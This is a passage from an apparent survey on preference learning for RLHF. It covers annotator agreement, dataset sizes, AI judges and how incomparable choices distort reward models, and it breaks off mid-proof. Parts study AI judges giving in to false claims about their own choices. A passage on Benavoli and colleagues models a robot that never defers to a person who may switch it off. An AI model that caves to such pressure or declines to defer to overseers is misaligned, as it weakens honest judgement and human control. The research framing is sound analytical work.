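Evidence from text gives only mixed support to the assumption that comparisons are more reliable than ratings. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measured reliability for translations on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People agreed with themselves more when they compared two translations (0.51) than when they rated one on a five-point scale (0.40). Agreement between people was almost the same for comparisons (0.24) and ratings (0.23). *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) reports that after unreliable data was filtered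 out, people agreed more on ratings (0.51) than on comparisons (0.39). However, one filter removed inconsistent raters and the other removed disputed translations, so this does not show that ratings are better in general.

The two kinds of question can also lead to different rankings. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators rated answers from 1 to 7, either one at a time or in pairs. The rankings disagreed on 58% of 500 pairs, perhaps because people notice different qualities when they see two answers side by side.

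Some ratings seem to express no preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an annotator who scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, people rated how harmful requests were, and in 17% of cases the same person's scores for two wordings of the same request differed by more than 30 points. Less consistent annotators also tended to rate requests as less harmful, so their inconsistency cannot be treated as random noise that averages out. However, these were scores out of 100, and a person whose scores drift from day to day may still compare two answers consistently.

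Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their choice in a comparison is swapped. Fifty annotators chose between two chatbot answers and then explained their choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one, and annotators missed 91% of these swaps. Some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. This is a good reason to distrust written explanations, including those that researchers use to find out which features matter. It does not show that the original choices were arbitrary, because annotators could not see the two answers side by side when they explained themselves.

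### From thousands of comparisons to millions

Work on language models collected comparisons on a much larger scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) and *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) started with comparisons of summaries. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended this to responses to many kinds of instructions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) and *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) used comparisons of conversations. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combined human and AI judgements.

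| Work | Preference data | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | 60,000 for summaries | – |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | 65,000 | 77% between annotators and researchers |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | 73% between annotators |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | 170,000 | 63% between annotators and researchers |
| Touvron and colleagues, 2023 | 1.4 million | – |
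| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | 40 million, mostly with AI labels | – |

The rows count slightly different things. Ouyang and colleagues asked people to rank four to nine answers to each prompt. Four answers form 6 pairs and nine form 36, so 33,000 prompts produce between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking are not independent, because misreading one answer can affect every pair that includes it.

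A model can easily learn its annotators' shortcuts. The earliest summarization models, from Ziegler and colleagues, mostly copied whole sentences from the article, and annotators liked the results, possibly because copied sentences are an easy sign of accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues then worked much more closely with their annotators, who agreed with the researchers about as often (77%) as the researchers agreed with one another (73%).

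A network that had to learn to read from 65,000 comparisons could not realistically also learn a reward for arbitrary text from them. A pretrained language model already has internal features for grammar, topic, tone and much of what makes an answer correct. To turn it into a reward model, developers replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single score. The comparisons then mainly have to determine how much the existing features should count, although training usually adjusts the rest of the network too. The model that writes the answers is also pretrained, so it produces text worth comparing from the start, whereas an untrained robot twitches on the spot.

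The totals grew anyway. A chatbot has to answer medical questions, write poems and refuse dangerous requests, and the right balance between brevity and detail in one task is a poor guide to the right balance in the others. As with robots, an improving model also needs fresh comparisons, which get harder to judge.

Disagreement between annotators increases the number of comparisons needed. If two annotators make independent mistakes equally often, 73% agreement means that each is wrong 16% of the time, and 63% agreement means that each is wrong 25% of the time. Each answer then provides 0.36 bits of information at 73% agreement and 0.20 bits at 63%, so annotators who agree 63% of the time have to give almost twice as many answers to provide the same information. This calculation treats every disagreement as a mistake, which exaggerates the problem if people have different goals.

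Reward models can learn from large datasets despite many random errors. Wu reversed some of the labels in Bai and colleagues' data and trained reward models on them. With 10% of labels reversed, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The average gap between the scores of better and worse answers halved when 16% of labels were reversed for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Reversing the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than reversing the clearest 30%, although a single confident mistake weighs more in the Bradley–Terry loss. Accuracy was a poor warning sign, because it stayed above 61% for the small model even when 30% of labels were reversed at random.

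More data helps little if it was collected to answer a different question. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests the reward models that Liu and colleagues trained on their very large dataset. Given a user's question and personal details, those models correctly predicted which answer the user would strongly prefer in only 58.8% of cases. A much simpler model reached 72.8%, close to the 74% at which people repeated their own strong preferences. This simpler model learned weights for about a dozen features, such as whether an answer made unwarranted assumptions about the user, from fewer than 300 comparisons. A language model had proposed the features after reading examples of people's choices, and it also scored the answers on many of them.

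This is the linear utility function from before 2017, except that no designer had to choose the features or write formulas for them. Pretraining on huge amounts of text made this possible, so the whole system needed a lot of data even though it needed few comparisons.

### AI models as annotators

An AI annotator, like a human one, gets a request, two answers and instructions for judging them. It then names the better answer or gives each a probability of being better. Its judgement can depend on which answer comes first, so careful researchers ask again with the order reversed. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a language model and a list of written principles to produce 183,000 comparisons about harmlessness, but they still used 135,000 human comparisons about helpfulness.

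*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to robots. A model that can interpret images was given a written goal and two pictures from a robot's attempts. It described both pictures, then picked the one closer to the goal or marked them as no different. The researchers discarded the undecided pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. The labels were more accurate when one picture showed clearly more progress. Single pictures can show whether a drawer is open, but not whether the arm moved smoothly or dangerously fast, which a person watching a video would often notice.

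How well AI annotators match people depends heavily on which pairs researchers count. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares an AI judge with one native speaker in each of three languages. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) tests AI judges on research proposals. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* supplies a case in which only the user knows the right answer:

| What they compared | Pairs counted | Agreement with people |
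|---|---|---|
| Answers in English, Korean and Chinese | Both sides picked a winner | 88% to 93% |
| Research proposals | 39 pairs with clear, stable verdicts | 87% |
| Answers with and without personal details | Users' strong preferences | 60% |

The two high figures leave out the difficult pairs. On the research proposals, people agreed with one another only slightly better than chance (0.24 on the scale used for translations), and the main AI judge gave the same verdict in both orders for only 950 of 1,200 pairs. The low figure comes from the users themselves, who chose the personalised answer much less often than the AI judge did, even though it had the same personal details. Making the writing model use personal details more aggressively also made users less likely to prefer the result, so an agent trained on this judge's labels could learn to personalise answers in ways that many users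 dislike.

AI judges can also lose track of their choices. Wu told fifteen models that they had preferred the answer they had actually rejected. Nine almost always objected. But when Wu named their real choice and pressed them to change it, the median model gave in 91% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim in 1.5% of cases when it could reread its reasons and in 52% when it had recorded only its choice. Most labelling systems never challenge the judge's choice, so this matters less for ordinary comparisons than for conversations in which the judge has to defend it.

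AI labels therefore reduce the number of human comparisons needed but do not replace all of them. People write the principles, and their earlier comparisons helped to train many of the models that now act as judges. Liu and colleagues used human-verified preferences to guide the AI labelling of their much larger collection. Researchers also need fresh human judgements to find out where an AI judge is wrong. For example, they learned that the judge overvalued personal details only by comparing its choices with the users' own.

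### Human comparisons beside automatic checks and written criteria

Training on some tasks no longer needs human preferences, because a program can check the answer to a maths problem or run tests on code. DeepSeek (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used such checks to train reasoning, but still used learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) similarly says that preference data may become less important as automatic checks spread, but remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. Companies publish too little about their latest models to show how much of the training uses preference data.

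Written grading criteria, often called rubrics, can help evaluate some tasks that have no single correct answer, such as writing a research report. An AI judge can check whether a report cites recent evidence or addresses the main objection, but someone still has to decide which criteria matter for each question. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* uses the 5,651 expert comparisons to train a language model to write these criteria, rather than to train a reward model directly. The language model learns to write criteria that favor the reports the experts chose.

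On new pairs, scoring reports with the criteria identified the preferred one 65.7% of the time. The paper treats the experts' 71.4% agreement with one another as a practical upper limit. That limit is too low, because a model that always predicted the majority view would agree with a randomly chosen expert more often than a second expert does. Experts can also find mistakes more easily in criteria than in a single score, because they can read the criteria and object to one. But if experts disagree about how much two criteria should count, the rubric can still use only one weighting.

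## What goes wrong when two behaviours cannot be ranked

A single annotator may also have no fixed weighting between two criteria, and then she cannot say which of two behaviours is better. Most methods record a tie, discard the pair or make her choose anyway. Each can cause the reward model to encode a preference she does not have.

### Why an annotator may not answer

Someone who watches clips of two crossings by the delivery robot and picks neither may lack information. One clip may end just before the robot reaches a person, or she may not know whether the parcel is urgent. A longer clip or a clearer question would help her answer.

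She may also see almost no difference, for example between crossings of 20.0 and 20.1 seconds, but then a wrong answer does very little harm.

Or she may face a real conflict because one crossing is faster and the other is safer. She has already seen everything she needs, so a longer clip will not help, and the choice may matter a great deal.

Drago and colleagues distinguish conflict from incomplete data, ambiguous questions and annotator lapses, and point out that practical methods discard the pair in all these cases. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) distinguish conflict from near-equality in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They model near-equality with a single utility and a threshold, so that the annotator picks an option only if its advantage exceeds the threshold. They model conflict with several utilities that rank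 the options differently.

The field's notation can obscure the difference between two options that an annotator finds equally good and two that she cannot rank. Wirth and colleagues call two options indifferent when the annotator strictly prefers neither, which is true in both cases.

### Aumann's argument and the small-improvement test

Standard utility theory assumes completeness, but Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version that does not. He considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. Like some of the others, it describes real people inaccurately, but he also found it hard to accept as a standard for rational people.

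Aumann's reasons were practical. Some choices are so hypothetical that a person will never face them, and others are too complex for her to judge honestly. She may also have rough preferences without an exact boundary. In Aumann's example, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but would prefer the lottery if the chances were reversed. She is unwilling to name the exact chance at which she would switch, and Aumann doubted that rationality requires her to.

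The same can happen with three crossings, scored so that higher numbers are better:

| Crossing | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| A+ | 4 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 3 |

Behaviour A+ is both faster and safer than behaviour A, so the annotator prefers it. Behaviour B is safer than both but slower, and she cannot rank it against either.

She is not indifferent between A and B. If they were equally good for her, anything better than A would also be better than B, but A+ is better than A and she does not prefer it to B. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces versions of it to the 1950s and gives a well-known example by Joseph Raz, who compared successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. A slightly better legal career does not seem better than the musical one, so the two original careers were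 not equally good.

Testing whether a small improvement to one option changes an annotator's preference can wrongly indicate a conflict when the options are nearly equal. Suppose an annotator has a single utility but notices only differences greater than 0.5, and the utilities are 10 for A, 10.4 for B and 10.6 for A+, the improved version of A. She can tell A+ from A, but she cannot tell B from either of them, so her answers are the same as in a real conflict. A larger improvement would separate the two cases. If A+ had a utility above 11, it would beat B by more than 0.5 and she would notice. In a real conflict, where A is faster and B is safer, even a large gain in A's speed may not settle her preference.

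Dropping completeness does not mean giving up utilities. In Aumann's theory, a preferred option still has a higher utility, but a higher utility no longer implies a preference. Many different utilities can then fit the same person:

| Weight on speed | Weight on safety | Utility of A | Utility of A+ | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 8.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 3 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

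All three sets of weights put A+ above A, which is her only preference, but one puts B last, another puts it in the middle and the third puts it first. An agent that maximises any of these utilities will never choose A when A+ is available, so a single utility can still produce acceptable behaviour. However, each utility contains a trade-off between speed and safety that she never made, and the agent will apply it to situations that nobody asked her about.

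### Is a hard choice only uncertainty?

Some philosophers reply that she does have a complete ranking and just does not know it. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021), in *Consequences of comparability*, argue that preferring one thing to another means liking it more. They say that if someone likes neither of two things more than the other, she must like them equally, because of the logic of words such as "more". Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, defend this principle for comparisons in general, as long as both things can have the quality in question. They conclude that the pattern with A, A+ and B is impossible, though they expect almost everyone else to disagree. They think it seems possible because people mistake not knowing of a preference for not having one.

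Others attribute the difficulty to vagueness. There may be no definite answer to whether A is better than B, worse or equally good, just as there may be none to whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Ruth Chang, in *Hard Choices* (2017), rejects the explanation that we just don't know how the options compare. She argues that the options in a hard choice are comparable but "on a par", a relation different from better, worse and equally good.

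None of these views is a good reason to record a tie. Even if the annotator has a complete ranking that she does not know, it would be a coincidence if A and B were exactly equal. Suppose her weight on speed is w, her weight on safety is 1 − w, and w is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A is better than B if w is above 0.5, and A+ is better than B if w is above 0.385. This gives the following probabilities:

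- A is better than B: 50%
- A+ is better than B: 62%
- A+ is better than A: 100%

An algorithm can represent this uncertainty by keeping many possible weights, as Sadigh's method for the simulated car did. The philosophical dispute over whether she has a hidden weight matters more for judging whether further questions will help. Time to think or better questions may reveal a hidden weight, but if she has none, more questions about the trade-off will either get no answer or lead her to make one up.

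### Recording a tie

Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a preference for each option, and the policy races of 2014 gave each side half a point for an incomparable pair. If an algorithm scores both of the annotator's unranked pairs this way, A with B and A+ with B, no utility function can fit all her answers. The ties require U(A) = U(B) and U(A+) = U(B), so U(A+) = U(A), but she prefers A+ to A.

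The Bradley–Terry model has to compromise. Suppose all three pairs have equal weight. The loss is lowest when the predicted number of wins for each option equals the recorded number:

| Option | Recorded wins |
|---|---|
| A+ | 1 against A + 0.5 against B = 1.5 |
| B | 0.5 against A+ + 0.5 against A = 1 |
| A | 0 against A+ + 0.5 against B = 0.5 |

Write σ for the logistic function, so that σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The fit then follows in four steps:

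1. B's predicted wins must add up to 1, so σ(U(B) − U(A+)) + σ(U(B) − U(A)) = 1. Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), this means that U(A+) − U(B) = U(B) − U(A). B is therefore exactly halfway between the other two. Call each gap x.
2. A+'s predicted wins must add up to 1.5, so σ(2x) + σ(x) = 1.5.
3. Writing t for exp(−x) turns this into 1/(1 + t²) + 1/(1 + t) = 1.5, which simplifies to 3t³ + t² + t = 1. The only positive solution is t = 0.469, so x = 0.756.
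4. The predicted preference for A+ over B, and for B over A, is σ(0.756) = 68%. For A+ over A it is σ(1.513) = 82%.

The fitted model thus contains two preferences the annotator does not have and understates the one she does. An agent that maximises the fitted utility will choose B over A every time, even though the numbers may look like mild uncertainty.

If the utility is a weighted sum of speed and safety, the same fit gives weights of 0.92 and 1.18. One unit of safety is worth 1.27 units of speed, a rate that comes entirely from which options are in the data. Suppose the data also include B+, with a speed of 0.5 and a safety of 4. She prefers B+ to B but cannot rank it against A or A+. If the fit weights all six pairs equally and scores the unranked ones as ties, it gives speed and safety equal weights. A and B then have equal utility, although neither option has changed.

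The predictions also depend on how often the algorithm asks about each pair. With the original three options, the fit changes as follows:

| Questions about A+ and A for each question about either other pair | Predicted preference for A+ over A | Predicted preference for A+ over B, and for B over A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58% | 54% |
| 1 | 82% | 68% |
| 10 | 97% | 84% |

Extra answers to the easy question make the model more confident about the real preference, but also about the two false ones. More data does not correct the error unless the model can represent two behaviours as unranked. Models with a separate answer for incomparability are designed to do this.

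These effects follow from the formula, so they do not show how often such triples occur in real datasets. They are consistent with the B-Pref result that ties can help, because the ties in B-Pref marked returns that really were close.

### Discarding the pair

If the algorithm discards both unranked pairs, only the preference for A+ over A remains. This avoids the contradiction, but where the model ranks B then depends on how it generalises.

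Suppose the utility is again a weighted sum, and the fitting procedure penalises the sum of the squared weights. The fitted weights are then proportional to the difference between A+ and A, which is 1 for speed and 0.5 for safety. Speed therefore counts twice as much as safety, and B comes last. Now suppose A+ had a speed of 3.5 and a safety of 1 instead. The difference would be 0.5 for speed and 1 for safety, so safety would count twice as much as speed and B would come first. The annotator would have judged A+ better than A in both cases.

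With a neural reward model, B's score is harder to predict because it can depend on the network's starting weights, the other comparisons and which other clips B resembles. Discarding the pair also wastes the time the annotator spent on it and removes useful information. Drago and colleagues point out that a refusal to choose shows where the objectives conflict.

Some recent methods try to avoid showing people pairs that are difficult to compare. People often struggle to state a clear preference between similar segments. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore learns a numerical description of each trajectory in which clearly distinguished segments lie far apart, and uses it to choose less ambiguous questions. It did better than earlier methods with imperfect simulated annotators and with real human answers. *SENIOR* (2025) selects pairs of segments with clearly different motion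 because people find them easier to compare.

The experiments by Mu and colleagues are evidence that clearer questions help. But similarity mainly indicates that two behaviours are nearly equal in value. A and B look very different, since one robot is fast and the other keeps its distance, so a rule that favours different movements could easily select this pair. An algorithm that also learned to avoid conflicts would collect few answers about the trade-off between speed and safety, and the model would have to fill the gap, as it does when such comparisons are discarded. Better average performance does not show whether the annotator would accept the resulting trade-off.

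### Forcing an answer

If the annotator has only two buttons, she needs some way to choose between A and B. A tie-breaking habit then looks like a trade-off:

| Habit when she cannot decide | Her answers | What a weighted sum implies |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the faster crossing | A over B, A+ over B | A unit of speed is worth more than a unit of safety |
| Choose the safer crossing | B over A, B over A+ | A unit of safety is worth more than 1.6 units of speed |

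Both sets of answers are consistent with her preference for A+ over A. Checking for contradictions or repeating the questions would reveal nothing, because she would follow the same habit each time.

Suppose she tosses a coin for each forced answer instead. The two answers then have four equally likely combinations, three of which fit a complete ranking. In the fourth, she chooses A over B and B over A+. With her real preference for A+ over A, this forms a cycle in which each option wins once, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same utility and her preference for A+ over A is lost. Over many repetitions, her choices would approach an even split on both pairs, and the fit would be the same as with ties.

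Benavoli and colleagues analyse a case between a fixed habit and a coin toss. The annotator combines her two utilities with a weight, as she would if she had a fixed trade-off, but the weight varies a little from one answer to the next. If it varies around one half, the chance that she chooses x over y is approximately

Φ(average advantage of x / (τ × |difference in speed − difference in safety|)).

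Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is similar in shape to the logistic function, and τ measures how much the weight varies. The average advantage is the mean of x's advantages in speed and in safety. When one option is better on speed and the other on safety, the two differences have opposite signs, so the denominator is large and the answers look noisy. With τ = 0.1, the three crossings give:

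| Choice | Average advantage | Denominator | Chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ or A | 0.75 | 0.05 | Almost 100% |
| A+ or B | 0.75 | 0.65 | 88% |
| A or B | 0 | 0.60 | 50% |

A+ has the same average advantage over A as over B, but the answers about B are 13 times as noisy. The Bradley–Terry model assumes equal noise for every pair, so the 88% leads it to estimate that B is closer to A+ than A is. It again ranks B above A, even though she chooses each of them half the time.

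This pattern also gives some support to the view that she has a complete ranking. Dorr and colleagues suggest that someone who wants to define preference by behaviour could say that a person prefers whichever option she is more disposed to choose. By that definition, she prefers A+ to B and is indifferent between A and B. Forced choices would then reveal her ranking if the algorithm allowed for unequal noise. But if the same option always appeared on the left, the definition would also count a habit of pressing the left button as a preference for that option.

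Benavoli and colleagues model a robot that has learned from such answers and can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a person who may switch it off. A robot that is certain what the person wants gains nothing by deferring to someone who sometimes chooses the worse option. If forced choices make a rational person look error-prone, such a robot will never defer to her. Letting a fully rational person say that options are incomparable removes the problem, because deferring to her is then never worse than acting or doing nothing. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment methods, which usually force a choice, are "flawed from the start".

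That conclusion rests on a mathematical argument, not on measurements of annotators. The 1,000 simulations gave each simulated person a single utility, so they did not test forced choices between incomparable options, but they did confirm that a robot with no representation of its uncertainty never defers to a person who makes mistakes. A robot that represents its uncertainty may still defer, even if the person's answers look noisy. The argument also depends on the annotator's answers varying. If she answers from a fixed habit, she looks perfectly reliable, so the robot has no reason to distrust her, even though it learns the wrong trade-off from her answers.

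B-Pref measured the harm from noisy answers, but its simulated annotators made errors about one hidden reward rather than choosing between options they could not rank.

### Annotators who differ for hidden reasons

A group of annotators can produce the same data even if each of them has a complete ranking. Suppose half care only about speed and half only about safety. They all prefer A+ to A, because it is better on both, but split evenly between A and B, and between A+ and B. If the dataset does not record who gave each answer, it is on average the same as one from a single annotator whose unranked pairs count as ties. The Bradley–Terry fit is also the same. It places B in the middle and gives a 68% preference for A+ over B, 68% for B over A, and 82% for A+ over A.

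Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that influences the answers but is absent from the data, such as a difference between people. They proved that when there is hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. In the example, A+ wins 75% of its comparisons on average, B wins 50% and A wins 25%.

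Averaging the annotators' utilities would give a different result. If half the group scores each crossing by its speed and half by its safety, the averages are 2.25 for A+ and 1.5 for both A and B. Borda count still puts B ahead of A because B does better against A+.

Counting wins also ignores how much is at stake for each person. Suppose nine people out of ten slightly prefer a robot that passes close to them, because it is faster, and gain 1 point each. The tenth uses a walking frame, could fall, and loses 50 points. The average change is (9 × 1 − 50) / 10 = −4.1, but if everyone answers consistently, the close pass wins 90% of the comparisons. The reward model will favour the close pass, and collecting more answers from the same group won't change that.

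Borda count also gives annotators a reason to answer dishonestly. If everyone who cares only about safety claimed to prefer A to A+, the group would split evenly on that pair too. All three options would then score the same, so B would no longer rank below A+. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that such incentives exist, but not how often real annotators act on them.

They instead learn a distribution of scores for each option rather than a single number. In the example, B would get a score of 0 from half the group and 3 from the other half, and the designer could see from the wide spread that something is missing. They tested this on chatbot data that mixed judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and the method detected the hidden difference between the two. Using the distribution to score answers cautiously also made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to jailbreaks,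 which are prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. This is experimental evidence that hidden context matters in real preference data, though the hidden difference here came from the instructions to annotators rather than from a single person's inability to choose.

A wide spread of answers can mean that two groups disagree or that one person is torn. Recording who gave each answer and repeating some questions can help tell these apart, because people with different but settled priorities will mostly repeat their choices, while someone who is torn may change hers. But the people who changed their minds about personalised chatbot answers after three days may have been comparing answers that were nearly equally good, and repeating a question cannot distinguish a near-tie from a real conflict. Asking again with one answer clearly improved would be more informative, because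 a large enough improvement should settle a near-tie but may leave a conflict unresolved.

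## 2022 to 2026: models in which an annotator can decline to rank

A single utility cannot represent the answer "neither", so some reward models have several utilities, one for each objective. Most of these models still produce a complete ranking, either by assuming that some objectives take priority or by having the annotator answer narrower questions. A model from July 2026 instead treats a refusal to rank as an answer and learns from it.

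### Objectives in order of priority

The ordered rewards in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* are lexicographic, meaning that they work like the letters of words in a dictionary. Each reward also has a threshold, and smaller differences do not count. Suppose the delivery robot's annotator puts safety first, with a threshold of 10 cm. A crossing that stays 20 cm further from people then wins, however slow it is. If the gap is only 5 cm, the faster crossing wins. To allow for mistakes, the model makes each step a matter of chance:

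P(first option wins on this reward) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (difference in reward − threshold))).

A larger a means more consistent answers. If neither option wins on the top reward, the next reward decides.

Ordering the rewards changed the result in an application to liver transplants in the United States. The researchers counted each transplant as a preference for the recipient over everyone else waiting, which produced 2.45 million preferences from 3,942 livers. They described each patient by need (how soon the patient would die without a transplant) and benefit (how many extra days of life a transplant would add). With a single reward, one day of need counted as much as 1.6 days of benefit, so a large enough benefit could outweigh any need. The ordered rewards put need first, so once two patients differed by more than about 65 days of need, practically no benefit could make up for it.

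Thresholds can make preferences circular. For example, three crossings might last 20, 18 and 16 seconds and stay 50, 42 and 34 cm away from people. The 18-second crossing beats the 20-second one because it is faster and the 8 cm difference in distance is below the threshold. The 16-second crossing beats the 18-second one for the same reason. But the 20-second crossing beats the 16-second one because it stays 16 cm farther from people, which is above the threshold.

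An order of priority is also different from a refusal to rank. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) connects such an order to another axiom of utility theory, continuity. This axiom requires that, for any three outcomes, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Someone who would not accept even the smallest risk of death for a faster recovery violates it. Hausner (1954) showed that preferences that satisfy completeness and the other standard axioms, but not continuity, correspond to a list of utilities in order of priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* extends this result to rewards collected step by step.

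Such a list lets a designer make avoiding a patient's death the first priority without inventing a penalty of −60. To train a policy on it, an algorithm can follow the definition in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). It keeps only the policies that come within a small tolerance of the best result on the first reward, chooses among those on the second reward, and so on. But completeness still holds, so every pair has a ranking. A lexicographic model would misrepresent an annotator who cannot choose between a fast crossing and a safe one, because she has not put safety first.

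### Narrower questions

An annotator who declines to rank two crossings may still be able to say which is faster and which is safer. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate reward model for each of several teachers, using only that teacher's answers. In its motivating example, ordinary operators can judge whether a robot placed an object correctly, but only experts can judge wear or the stability of its grip, so pooling the answers would dilute what the experts know.

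A teacher in LEMUR may also have several objectives, whose weights are given to the algorithm in advance. The algorithm varies these weights slightly from one question to the next, because answers under a single weighting would identify only one combination of the underlying rewards. On four simulated tasks, including hopping and closing a drawer, LEMUR came closer than the competing methods to an agent trained on the true rewards.

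In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) go further and tell the annotator how to weigh the objectives in each question. If one crossing is 3 points better on speed than another and 3 points worse on safety, weights of 80% on speed and 20% on safety put it ahead by 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 points. With the weights reversed, it is 1.8 points behind. The agent learns a policy that takes the weights as an input, so a user can change them later without retraining.

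Mu, Luan and Jia proved that, with perfect answers, asking about each objective separately is enough to find every Pareto-optimal policy. If one policy is faster and another is safer, the algorithm can infer that neither dominates without the annotator saying so. However, she must answer one question per objective and be able to judge each objective separately.

Weighted questions are more demanding for the annotator. Drago and colleagues object that she would have to put numbers on speed and safety before she could apply a ratio of 80 to 20, and that comparisons were used to avoid such numbers. Mu, Luan and Jia assume that she can compare any two segments under any weights. Their tests used a program that calculated its answers from the true rewards, so they do not show whether people can make these comparisons. Their format also uses one label for both "equally good" and "unclear", which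 brings back the problem of recording a conflict as a tie.

### Four answers and several utilities

Drago and colleagues place no such demands on the annotator. She sees two trajectories and answers that the first is better, worse, equal or incomparable. Fürnkranz and colleagues had allowed for the same four cases in 2012, but without utilities. The new model gives each trajectory one utility per objective and calculates four scores from the differences between the two trajectories:

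| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Better | sum of the differences / 2 |
| Worse | −(sum of the differences) / 2 |
| Equal | α |
| Incomparable | γ × spread of the differences + β |

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of all four exponentials. α and β represent how inclined she is in general to answer "equal" or "incomparable", and γ is her sensitivity to conflict. The spread is the standard deviation of the differences, multiplied by the square root of the number of objectives. With two objectives, this is the gap between the two differences, divided by √2.

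Take α = 0.5, β = −1 and γ = 1, and suppose the first crossing is 3 points better on speed and 3 points worse on safety. The sum is 0, so "better" and "worse" both score 0. "Equal" scores 0.5. The gap is 6, so "incomparable" scores 6/√2 − 1 = 3.24. The exponentials are 1, 1, 1.65 and 25.6, and the probability of "incomparable" is 25.6 / 29.2, or 88%. Other differences give the following:

| Difference in speed and safety | Better | Worse | Equal | Incomparable |
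|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 91% | 0% | 7% | 2% |
| (3, −3) | 3% | 3% | 6% | 88% |
| (0, 0) | 25% | 25% | 41% | 9% |
| (6, 0) | 42% | 0% | 3% | 54% |

In the earlier example, the model can reproduce the annotator's judgements, which no single utility could fit. Crossing A had a speed of 3 and a safety of 0, A+ had 4 and 0.5, and B had 0 and 3. The most likely answers under the model are "incomparable" for A and B (88%) and for A+ and B (90%), and "better" for A+ compared with A (44%, against 35% for "equal").

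If the annotator has only one objective and never answers "incomparable", the model becomes Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which allows ties. If there are also no ties, it becomes the Bradley–Terry model.

In the last row of the table, one crossing is 6 points faster and equally safe, so it is plainly better, but the model's most likely answer is "incomparable". This happens because the spread measures how much the differences vary in size, whether or not they point in opposite directions. Drago and colleagues show that, with two objectives, γ must be below 0.71 to prevent this. Lowering it to 0.5 raises "better" to 81% for the difference (6, 0), but it also lowers "incomparable" to 46% for the real conflict (3, −3).

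With three objectives, γ has to lie between 0.31 and 0.61. Below 0.31, the model can predict a clear preference for an option that is much better on two objectives and much worse on the third. With four objectives, the two limits meet at 0.58, so no value of γ satisfies both requirements. The same is true with more than four objectives.

### Why fitting the model is harder

The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the difference in utility, so it has no separate valleys where a fitting procedure could get stuck, but the four-answer loss does. With the numbers above, the loss for an "incomparable" answer is 0.13 when the fitted difference is either (3, −3) or (−3, 3), and 2.39 halfway between them, at (0, 0). The answer shows that one crossing is faster and the other safer, but not which is which.

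A better formula would not help. Drago and colleagues set minimum requirements for any model with the four answers. "Better" has to be the most likely answer when the first option is far ahead on everything, and "worse" when it is far behind. "Equal" has to be the most likely when there is no difference, and "incomparable" when the options are far apart in opposite directions. They proved that no model with two or more objectives can meet these requirements and keep the loss convex for all four answers. The proof follows the line of differences (x, −x) from one extreme to the other:

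1. At both ends, "incomparable" is the most likely of four answers, so its probability is above 25% and its loss levels off. A convex curve that levels off at both ends must be flat, so this probability is the same everywhere on the line. Call it p.
2. In the middle, "equal" has to be more likely than p. The two add up to at most 1, so p is below 50%.
3. At the ends, "equal" has to be less likely than p. With a convex loss, its probability can only fall from the middle to the ends if it falls all the way to zero.
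4. "Better" and "worse" must then share the remaining 1 − p at each end. Each has to stay below p, so each keeps a probability of more than 1 − 2p, which is above zero. Their losses therefore level off at both ends too, and their probabilities are also the same everywhere.
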